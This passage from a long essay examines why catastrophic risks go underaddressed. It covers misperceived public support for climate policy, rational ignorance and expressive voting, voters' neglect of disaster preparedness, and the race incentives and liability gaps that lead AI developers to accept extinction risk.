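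Selfishness doesn't explain this well, because the smoke could have harmed the people who sat still. Each of them seems to have looked at the others, seen calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

People make similar mistakes about climate change. Grist reports that Americans think only a minority supports policies such as a carbon tax, when most people do. Van Valkengoed told the magazine that one reason may be the myth that most people see climate change as distant. People also underestimate agreement among scientists. According to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, at least 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate, but average guesses in recent surveys in six European countries ranged from 65 to 71 percent.

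In 2024, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published the largest study of these misperceptions, a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. But on average, people thought that only 43 percent of others in their country would do so, and they underestimated the true share in every country.

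This could hold back action even if everyone judges the climate itself correctly. Many players in public-goods games contribute only if they expect others to, and people in Andre and colleagues' survey were more willing to pay when they thought others would. In an earlier US experiment by the same economists, people gave more to a climate charity after learning how many others were trying to fight climate change.

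But none of the people who said they would give up 1 percent of their income had to pay it. When the threshold was uncertain, students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment bought only about half the chips they had pledged. If people are no better at keeping their word on the climate, the share who would pay may be closer to 43 percent than to 69 percent.

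## Can it be rational for a voter to hold careless beliefs about a risk?

A voter who is wrong about climate change or AI loses almost nothing by it, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Farmers, by contrast, have a strong reason to get the weather right, because they can lose a crop by planting before the last frost. Some economists think this difference is why mistakes about public dangers last longer than mistakes about frost.

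### From ignorance to comfortable beliefs

The economist Anthony Downs compared the cost of political information with its value to a voter in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957). Suppose one party's policies would be worth $10,000 more to a voter than the other's, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which party is better is then worth at most a tenth of a cent to her. Downs concluded that most citizens do best to learn only what reaches them anyway, for example through small talk or the radio on the way to work. Economists call this rational ignorance.

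Most people would gain if the whole electorate were well informed, but each would gain just as much without doing the reading. An informed electorate is therefore a public good, and voters can free-ride on one another. Governments can force people to pay taxes, but Downs thought they couldn't force people to be well informed, since nobody can measure how much people know or agree on how much each citizen should know. Lobbyists do have a reason to study policy, because they can influence far more than one vote.

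*Democracy and Decision* (Brennan and Lomasky, 1994) argues that people vote mainly to express what they stand for, which would explain why they vote at all when a single vote matters so little. *Expressive voting and electoral equilibrium* (Brennan and Hamlin, 1998) compares voting to "cheering at a football match". Suppose a carbon tax would cost a man $1,000, and supporting it would make him feel slightly better about himself. He might reject the tax if the decision were his alone. But if his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, voting for the tax costs him a hundredth of a cent on average, so even a little satisfaction is worth more.

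Expressive voting can therefore produce more support for climate policy than people would choose to pay for. It can also make it easy to vote out of spite. Brennan and Lomasky expected both extremes, in a passage quoted by DBx (2019) in *Quotation of the Day*. The evidence that people vote this way is mixed. Jean-Robert Tyran and Alexander Wagner reviewed nine papers in 2016 and found that two supported the theory, three supported it weakly and four didn't support it.

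The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, extends the argument from votes to beliefs. He thinks people indulge in pleasant beliefs more when being wrong does them little harm. A nationalist who believes that foreign goods are junk will waste money if he shops by that belief, but voting by it does him almost no harm. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. He claims only that people think harder when a mistake would hurt them, not that they consciously weigh truth against comfort. For example, his economics students get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages causes unemployment, but they act as if it were true when they apply for jobs, and don't ask for a million dollars a year.

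Errors that voters find comforting do more damage to an election than ignorance does, because they push votes in the same direction. Suppose 10 voters out of 100 know that a flood barrier is worth building. If the other 90 guess at random, they split evenly and the barrier wins by 55 votes to 45. If 54 of the 90 vote against it because they like to think the floods won't return, it loses by 54 to 46.

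### When a belief shows which side someone is on

Other people can also reward or punish someone for a belief. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his co-authors give the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who might lose friends by worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who might lose hers by calling it a hoax. Neither person's opinion affects the climate, so each does best to agree with their colleagues. But if everyone forms beliefs this way, the country may fail to agree on facts it needs.

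To test this idea, Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 (*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, 2012). Participants also answered questions about their values and basic physics and biology, and solved 14 mathematical problems. People with higher science and maths scores were slightly less worried about climate change, whereas they should have been more worried if poor understanding were the main reason for a lack of concern.

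Values mattered far more. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference with individuals rated the risk 3.15 on average, while people with the opposite values rated it 7.4. In the first group, people with higher test scores were slightly less concerned, while in the second they were slightly more concerned, so the gap was widest among those who knew the most science and mathematics.

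The effects of knowledge were very small. Even in the more sceptical group, where the correlation was strongest (−0.12), test scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the differences in concern. The study is good evidence that knowing basic science doesn't make Americans agree about climate change, but much weaker evidence that people use their knowledge to defend their group's position.

Other surveys have often found a similar gap. According to *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change*, agreement with climate scientists rises with education among Democrats and independents, but stays level or falls among Republicans. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that educated people were more divided about global warming, but not about immigration. But in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, Kotz, Giese and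 colleagues (2026) studied 18,281 citizens and 714 politicians in eight countries and found no sign that education widened the divide between left and right.

Kahan's explanation for the gap is less well supported than the gap itself. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues showed people a table of results from an invented study of gun control. People who were good with numbers usually read the table more accurately, but this advantage disappeared when the right answer went against their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent study that reproduced this result, six that failed to and three with mixed results.

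Kahan had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped them just as much when the answer didn't. So political loyalty seems to bias people, but being good with numbers doesn't make the bias worse.

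Another possibility is that people are trying to be accurate but start from different beliefs. Someone who has read twenty studies that found warming has good reason to suspect a mistake in one that didn't, while someone who has heard mostly from sceptics has less reason to doubt it. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) asked Americans to judge arguments on both sides of the issue. Some could take their time, but others had to answer within 28 seconds and remember a pattern of dots as they read.

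When people had time to think, they judged the sceptical arguments more in line with what they already believed about the climate, whichever party they supported. Republicans who accepted that humans cause warming, for example, agreed less with these arguments when they could think freely. But party loyalty also had a separate effect, and it may have shaped those earlier beliefs. Bago and colleagues accept that some participants may have been defending their existing views rather than looking for the truth.

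If most people are reasoning honestly from bad information, better information should gradually improve their beliefs. That would count against Kahan and Caplan, but not necessarily against Downs, because a voter can reason honestly from what she has heard and still have no incentive to check her sources.

### Who can afford to be wrong about AI?

Most people's opinions about the dangers of AI affect their social lives far more than they affect AI. Someone may dismiss the danger because it sounds crazy, or take it seriously because doing so makes them feel clever. The easiest choice is to ignore the subject. A person with a few Nvidia shares has a slightly stronger reason to dismiss the danger, and even a weak reason may be enough when a mistaken opinion does its holder no harm. Investors lose money if they are wrong about a company's profits, but nobody could collect on a bet that AI will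 kill everyone, so markets do little to correct mistakes about extinction.

The argument weakens as a person's influence grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an election would change the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, an engineer's work at an AI company by 0.001 points, and a chief executive's decisions by 1 point. The table values a person's own life at $10 million.

| Who is mistaken | What the added risk costs them | Expected deaths worldwide |
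|---|---|---|
| A voter with a one in ten million chance of deciding the election | A tenth of a cent | 0.8 |
| The engineer | $100 | 80,000 |
| The chief executive | $100,000 | 80 million |

A selfish engineer with a large salary can easily ignore a risk that costs them $100. The chief executive has more influence over the outcome, and so has a much better reason to find out how dangerous the technology is. But an executive who expects to make billions might understand the danger and still accept it, so greater influence discourages careless beliefs more than it discourages reckless choices.

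Even very powerful people can be careless about what they believe when others suffer for their mistakes. Caplan gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who backed Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected genetics, even though Lysenko's ideas damaged Soviet farming and left ordinary people hungry. Marxist philosophers also condemned relativity and quantum mechanics, but Stalin left the physicists alone because he wanted an atomic bomb and bad physics would have kept him from getting one.

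Elected politicians don't seem to be more careful than their voters either. On a seven-point scale of belief in human-caused climate change, Kotz and colleagues put left-leaning politicians at 6.21 and left-leaning citizens at 5.46, but right-leaning politicians at 4.53 and right-leaning citizens at 4.89. Right-leaning politicians were further from the scientific consensus than their voters, although they had far more influence over climate policy. One reason may be that a politician's career depends more on the party than on the climate. Elections also favour politicians who sincerely share voters' mistakes, as Caplan argues in *The Logic of Collective Belief*, but that doesn't explain why these politicians were more sceptical than their voters.

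### A voter who cares about other people

The calculation so far includes only what voters gain for themselves. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, or $300 billion. If a vote for that candidate has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, its expected value to the country is $30,000, although the voter's own share is a hundredth of a cent.

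A larger country doesn't necessarily make a vote less valuable in this sense. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) explains that as the number of voters grows, the chance of deciding the election falls roughly in proportion, but more people benefit. The chance also depends on where the voter lives. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the 2008 presidential election it was about one in ten million in a few closely fought states, but one in 60 million for the average American voter. At the average chance, the vote in this example would be worth $5,000.

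Votes about catastrophic risks could be worth even more. Suppose one candidate would fund Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which would save American lives worth $1.27 trillion, and the other wouldn't. A vote with a one in ten million chance of deciding the election would be worth about $87,000 to the country after subtracting the package's cost, though less if the benefits come years later.

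Even slight concern for others can therefore make voting worthwhile. Someone who values a stranger's dollar as much as a cent of their own would value the $30,000 vote at about $300, enough to justify an hour at a polling station. Studying the issues is harder to justify. If twenty hours of reading raised this voter's chance of picking the better candidate from 50 to 60 percent, the reading would be worth $3,000 to the country but only $30 to the voter, or $1.50 an hour.

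Someone who valued strangers as much as themselves would value the same reading at $150 an hour. So if morality requires people to give strangers anything like equal weight, there is a reasonable case that voters have a duty to be informed, at least in a close election with a lot at stake. They may be able to meet that duty with less effort by following the advice of a well-informed group. Some people could do more good by not voting. A voter whose comfortable beliefs give her only a 40 percent chance of picking the better candidate does worse than a coin toss, and the philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that people who would vote badly should abstain.

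People who vote out of concern for others may still not check their beliefs. A voter who is already 95 percent sure which candidate is better sees only a 5 percent chance that further reading would change her vote for the better, so she will think it could be worth at most $1,500 to the country. If she is overconfident, she will underestimate how useful the reading would be.

### Could any evidence count against the theory?

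Caplan's theory of rational irrationality can explain any belief if every kind of comfort counts as a benefit. People who are calm about AI enjoy peace of mind, and people who are terrified of it enjoy feeling wiser than their neighbours. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related problem in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*. Many people believe in astrology, but few want their leaders to govern by it, and Cowen didn't see what in Caplan's theory stops voters from being far more irrational than they are. Caplan compares voters to diners at a buffet, who stop eating when they are full even though more food would cost them nothing. But that comparison fits any amount of irrationality unless someone can measure voters' appetite for it in advance.

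Caplan's theory makes a testable prediction, that people's beliefs should become more accurate when they have more to lose from being wrong. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. This fits the theory, but some participants may have already known the right answers and given wrong ones to support their side.

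Homeowners who turn down subsidised flood insurance, however, have a great deal to lose. If they are misjudging the danger, having little to lose from a mistake can't be the only reason people misjudge disasters.

The theory also does not imply that voters will underestimate a danger, since careless beliefs can exaggerate a risk as easily as they can play it down. Most Americans already say that AI is moving too fast, which is not a comforting belief. Rational ignorance fits these voters better, because they can worry about AI without learning which policies would make it safer.

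## Do elections punish governments that spend on prevention?

American voters have rewarded presidents for sending help after disasters, but not for preparing for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties with their votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. If voters generally behave this way, a government seeking re-election has little reason to prevent disasters, even when prevention is cheap and everyone judges the danger correctly.

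Healy and Malhotra divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. They tested whether the president's party gained votes where either kind of spending had risen in the three years before an election. They accounted for lasting differences between counties, national swings between elections, and the damage each county suffered.

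Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no clear effect. Within the margin of error, voters may have punished it modestly or rewarded it about a sixth as much as relief.

Federal budgets reflected how people voted. In an average year from 1985 to 2004, disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage, and the government spent $3.05 billion on relief but only $195 million on preparedness.

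### Where the $15 comes from

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of later damage. They first checked whether counties that received more preparedness money later suffered less damage. A 1 percent increase in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Nationally, the increase cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in one cycle.

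Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the defences lose 6 percent of their value a year and that the money spent on them could have earned 4 percent a year elsewhere. Together, these assumptions reduce the value of the savings by about a third for every four-year cycle of delay. The first cycle's savings are worth about $5 at the time of spending, the second's about $3.40, and the total over all future cycles is about $15.

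The margin of error runs from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average for past projects. Governments probably pay for the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would save less. But even $3 would be a good return, and voters gave presidents no visible credit for the spending.

### Impatience or money in hand?

Healy and Malhotra's tests don't suggest that voters are impatient, although the two researchers call voters myopic. Relief spending won about as many votes when they counted all three years before an election as when they counted only the last year. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so the problem isn't just that a later president gets the credit.

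Who received the money mattered more than when it was spent. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for collective purposes such as clearing debris, although both kinds arrived after the disaster. A farmer keeps all of a relief cheque but shares the benefit of a levee with everyone who lives behind it. Since only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, the study can't show whether voters would reward a government for grants to flood-proof their own homes.

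One prevention programme may have won votes. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to work with local businesses and community leaders to prepare for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in these places than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, but the programme was unusually visible, and participants valued it.

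French voters don't seem to reward prevention either. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied towns whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Disasters reduced a mayor's chances. Prevention plans lessened the effect of disasters on town budgets, but voters didn't reward mayors for them.

Morvan and Paty also blame voters' short-sightedness. But the same voters rewarded mayors for reducing debt, and much of the benefit of that comes later too. Voters may also have had little reason to credit the mayor for a prevention plan, because in France these plans are drawn up by the prefect, who represents the national government.

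Evidence that voters punish prevention is easier to find when prevention means regulation. According to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their district, and this shift was associated with losses in later elections. Most of the members who changed held safe seats, where they could lose votes and still win. Limits on emissions mostly benefit people elsewhere, so voters may object to paying for other people's protection rather than to prevention itself.

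### What people say they want

In surveys, Americans support far more prevention than their government provides. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48 percent to preparedness. From 1985 to 2010, preparedness received about 3 percent of what the federal government spent on the two.

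Bechtel and Mannino stress that 48 percent is less than half, while other researchers see it as strong support. The figure may not show weak or strong support, because someone with no opinion would probably split the money about evenly. Bechtel and Mannino's other results are more informative about what drives people's preferences. The most patient third of participants gave preparedness only about $2 million more than the least patient third, and people who had lived through a disaster gave no more than anyone else. Reading that preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion raised the average amount by about $5 million. Misjudging how well prevention works therefore seems to be part of the problem, but correcting it changed people's choices only a little.

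Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, tested whether people still support prevention when they have to consider its costs. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, before mentioning prevention, they asked participants what came to mind about spending on disasters. About 30 percent brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33 percent who brought up relief.

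The researchers then explained the difference between prevention and relief and warned that more spending might mean higher taxes. Asked which should have priority, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. The preference persisted after people read arguments for relief, and also in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent. By then, however, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points.

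Participants also rated a governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share of participants who said they would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

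Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections. One reason for the difference may be that participants knew almost nothing else about the governor. In a real election, a voter who wants better flood defences may still choose a candidate because of the economy, abortion or party loyalty.

In a referendum, people vote on one policy at a time, which avoids this problem. Gilens and colleagues found eleven referendums that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022 and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine, compared with about eight at the usual approval rate for such referendums, so prevention was at least not unpopular. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect, 67 percent approved it.

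But California's measure and several of the others relied on borrowing, which leaves much of the bill to future taxpayers. These measures show that voters will approve prevention, but not how much they would give up for it now.

### Do voters doubt that prevention works?

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) suggests that voters value prevention but don't expect politicians to deliver it. In 2018, 810 villagers in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, were each shown six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament and chose one from each pair. The candidates' records on a recent flood varied at random.

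| What the candidate had done | Effect on support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worked hard on a preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| Had a plan that limited the damage | +11 |
| Donated money to the village | +12 |
| Visited the disaster site | +16 |

Villagers gave candidates about as much credit for a plan that worked as for a donation, but less for working on a plan than for attending relief meetings. Hartmann concludes that villagers doubted preparedness would succeed. But the descriptions stated whether each candidate's plan had limited the damage, so such doubts can't easily explain why effort earned less credit. Hartmann also didn't ask villagers what they expected, and hadn't registered this hypothesis in advance. The evidence is firmer that voters reward prevention when they know it has worked. The large effect of a visit also suggests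 that they care about politicians showing up, whatever the visit achieves.

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found better evidence of doubt in a survey experiment published in 2012. Americans supported a policy less when its benefits came later, largely because they were less sure the benefits would arrive. Bechtel and Mannino report that in later experiments, support for long-term policies also depended on how much people trusted the officials who would carry them out.

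Doubt of this kind can look like impatience. Suppose a voter discounts the future at 4 percent a year. A guaranteed benefit of $100 in ten years is worth $68 to her today. If she also thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new government will cancel the programme, the benefit is worth only $24. Someone watching her choices would conclude that she discounts the future at almost 16 percent a year, although she cares about it as much as before. Making the programme harder to cancel would therefore help more than making her more patient.

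Voters may also have good reason to withhold credit from politicians who spend on prevention. In a 2019 model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, corrupt politicians can profit from building defences that nobody needs, and voters can't tell which defences are necessary. But the Americans in Gilens and colleagues' survey didn't find corruption a convincing reason to prefer relief to prevention, and in Malawi a candidate's corruption didn't change how much voters rewarded preparedness.

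General distrust of government doesn't explain the preference for relief over prevention either, because voters also doubt the government's ability to deliver relief. In Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (2026), only 34 percent of American voters were confident in the federal government's ability to respond to a disaster. Presidents have still won votes by providing relief.

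### Why support may not become votes

Successful prevention is hard to notice. Suppose a levee lowers the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. In 92 percent of four-year terms, no flood would have come even without the levee. In 2 percent, the town floods anyway and the levee looks like a waste of money. The levee prevents a flood in only about 6 percent of terms, and even then voters see nothing worse than high water. Villagers who face floods almost every year can compare one year with another, but nobody can do this for a new pandemic or a disaster caused by AI.

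The survey evidence and the election results could therefore both be right. The table shows how voters should react to information under four explanations for why prevention wins no votes:

| Why prevention wins no votes | Voters learn that a government spent more on it | Voters learn that it has already worked |
|---|---|---|
| They don't hear about it | Reward | Reward |
| They doubt it will work | Little reward | Reward |
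| They care little about later benefits | Little reward | Reward |
| They favour it but vote on other issues | Little reward | Little reward |

The governor experiment supports the first explanation, since participants rewarded prevention as soon as they heard about it. There is also fairly good evidence against simple impatience, since patience made little difference in Bechtel and Mannino's survey, and Jacobs and Matthews traced much of the effect of delay to uncertainty. The last explanation is much harder to rule out, because participants have so few other reasons to vote for or against imaginary candidates.

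Politicians may also misread the public. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the American public and state legislators. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' views on preparedness. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

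These legislators may be right about elections even if they misjudge public opinion. A legislator loses no votes by neglecting prevention if voters never hear about it or don't base their vote on it. Disaster victims also press harder for relief than potential victims do for prevention. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, argues in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support and is explained to voters. Most of the election studies find that voters don't punish this kind of spending. But a politician who has to cut something popular to pay for a levee needs some prospect of being rewarded by voters.

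An experiment in a real election could help separate the remaining explanations. Before the vote, researchers could write to some randomly chosen households about the incumbent's spending on flood defences, and to others about the damage those defences had already prevented. If both letters won votes, the main problem would be that voters don't hear about prevention, and politicians could fix it with publicity. If only the second did, voters would need to see results before rewarding the spending. If neither did, surveys would be a poor guide to how people vote, and prevention would need protection from electoral pressure, such as a budget that a new government couldn't easily cut.

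## Why do AI developers build what they say is dangerous?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both estimates. The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A willingness to leave the harm to others seems an odd explanation for building something so dangerous, because the builders would die too.

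### A small share of a very large loss

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people can care a lot about humanity's survival and still gain by putting it at risk. She imagines a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet, which the developer thinks has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career.

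For example, suppose the developer values humanity's survival ten times as much as their career. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of extinction is then worth a tenth of a career to them, so they will deploy the model if calling off the project would mean giving up half a career. Now suppose there is also a 90 percent chance that a rival would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway. Calling off the project would then lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth a hundredth of a career to them.

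Customers have the same problem. Grace's other example is a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. This person believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, but one purchase hardly matters, so they hire the AI lawyer.

The argument shows that developers will ignore most of the harm they might do, but they may also receive only a small part of the good. If a new model sped up medical research enough to save 100 million lives, most of the people saved would be strangers to its developers. If the same model had a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, so deploying it could still be better for people alive today than holding it back. Developers take too much risk only if the harm to others outweighs the benefits to others.

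### A race that every team would rather not run

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which every team suffers if any team causes a disaster. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus caution, wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a caution of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

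A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its caution by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because a safe AI is worth *e* more to the team if it is the team's own. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *d*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens when:

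s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, caution is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Each team would be better off if all five agreed to be completely safe. It would then have a 20 percent chance of building a safe AI, rather than the 8 percent chance it has in the race, where it must both win and avoid a disaster.

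The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
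| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up. When every team's skill is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, its caution is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

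There are exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. For example, when μ (the importance of skill) is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. When skill and enmity both matter less, making every team's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

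Nobody can measure enmity between AI companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the model does explain why developers would take risks that could kill them too. Even a team that fully counts its own death will take risks if it cares enough about who wins. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Elon Musk as saying "you can either be a spectator or a participant". He was once reluctant to work on AI but decided it would happen with or without him.

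The model leaves out two things that could make the real race safer. Its teams get no warning before the disaster, while real developers release a series of systems and can learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that caution always slows a team down, but in Gan's model of an AI company, most of the available safety came from computing power that would otherwise have served customers.

### When a company can't pay for the damage

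A company can lose no more than it owns, and lawyers call it judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $500 million, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims in full. If a precaution costing $1.5 billion removed the risk, the public would gain far more than that amount, but the shareholders would spend more than they could expect to save.

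Insurance can shift some of this cost back to the company. If the law required the developer to carry $200 billion of cover, a fair premium for a 1 percent risk would be $2 billion. If the insurer could verify that the precaution had removed the risk, it would no longer need to charge that premium, so the precaution would pay for itself.

But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to offset this, for example by monitoring customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information.

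Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit people who never bought the product, since companies already have a commercial reason to protect their own customers. He recommends requiring the largest AI developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophic risks from a single specialised insurer, which they would ideally own together. Developers couldn't meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. Joint owners would pay for one another's disasters, so they would have a reason to monitor one another. Trout's employer insures AI and could benefit from the proposal, but it didn't fund the research.

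Insurers can go bankrupt too, and in the example above, $200 billion of cover still leaves four fifths of the damage unpaid. Insurance does nothing directly about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. It could help indirectly if careless developers also cause smaller accidents, since insurers could raise those developers' premiums after each one.

### Sincere beliefs and convenient ones

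Developers may also build dangerous AI because they think it is worth the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Jones found in "The AI Dilemma" that people should accept fairly large risks for much longer lives, so someone with Amodei's hopes might build AI even if all the harm from failure fell on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argues that careful choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. His 10 to 25 percent is therefore an estimate for the world, and he may think his own company adds much less.

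Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about values. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. This suggests that optimists aren't simply indifferent to everyone else. But the study covers only what people said in public, so it can't show whether they reached their forecasts honestly or talked themselves into convenient ones.

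Developers may also build advanced AI because they believe that whoever took their place would do worse. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley gives the example of a company that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If staying in the race gives the company a 30 percent chance of building it first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 66 percent, compared with 60 percent if it drops out.

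This argument depends on how the company affects its rivals. If competition from the company makes them hurry and lowers their chance of a good outcome from 60 to 50 percent, the overall chance is only 59 percent, and the company should have dropped out. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic more than makes up for this by getting other companies to copy its safety practices. Several companies can also use the argument at once. If five each believe that they are the safest, all five will stay in the race, though at least four are wrong.

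Optimists are also more likely to start building. Suppose ten teams study a project that is in fact too dangerous, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one team will go ahead, even though the typical team judges correctly. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly notes that some people already thought in 2015 that controlling superhuman AI might be very hard, and none of them founded OpenAI.

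The same page argues that game theory explains only part of the race, and puts more weight on ordinary human failings, such as optimism about one's own plans and getting used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually swap double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The page also suggests that some leaders repeat the arguments without really believing them. As evidence of convenient reasoning, it notes that developers now say they must build AI before China does, but didn't say so when OpenAI began in 2015. That is suggestive, but Chinese companies are much stronger competitors now than they were then, so the new reason could be sincere. Comparing what the same people believed before and after they had money at stake would give better evidence.

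### Asking to be slowed down

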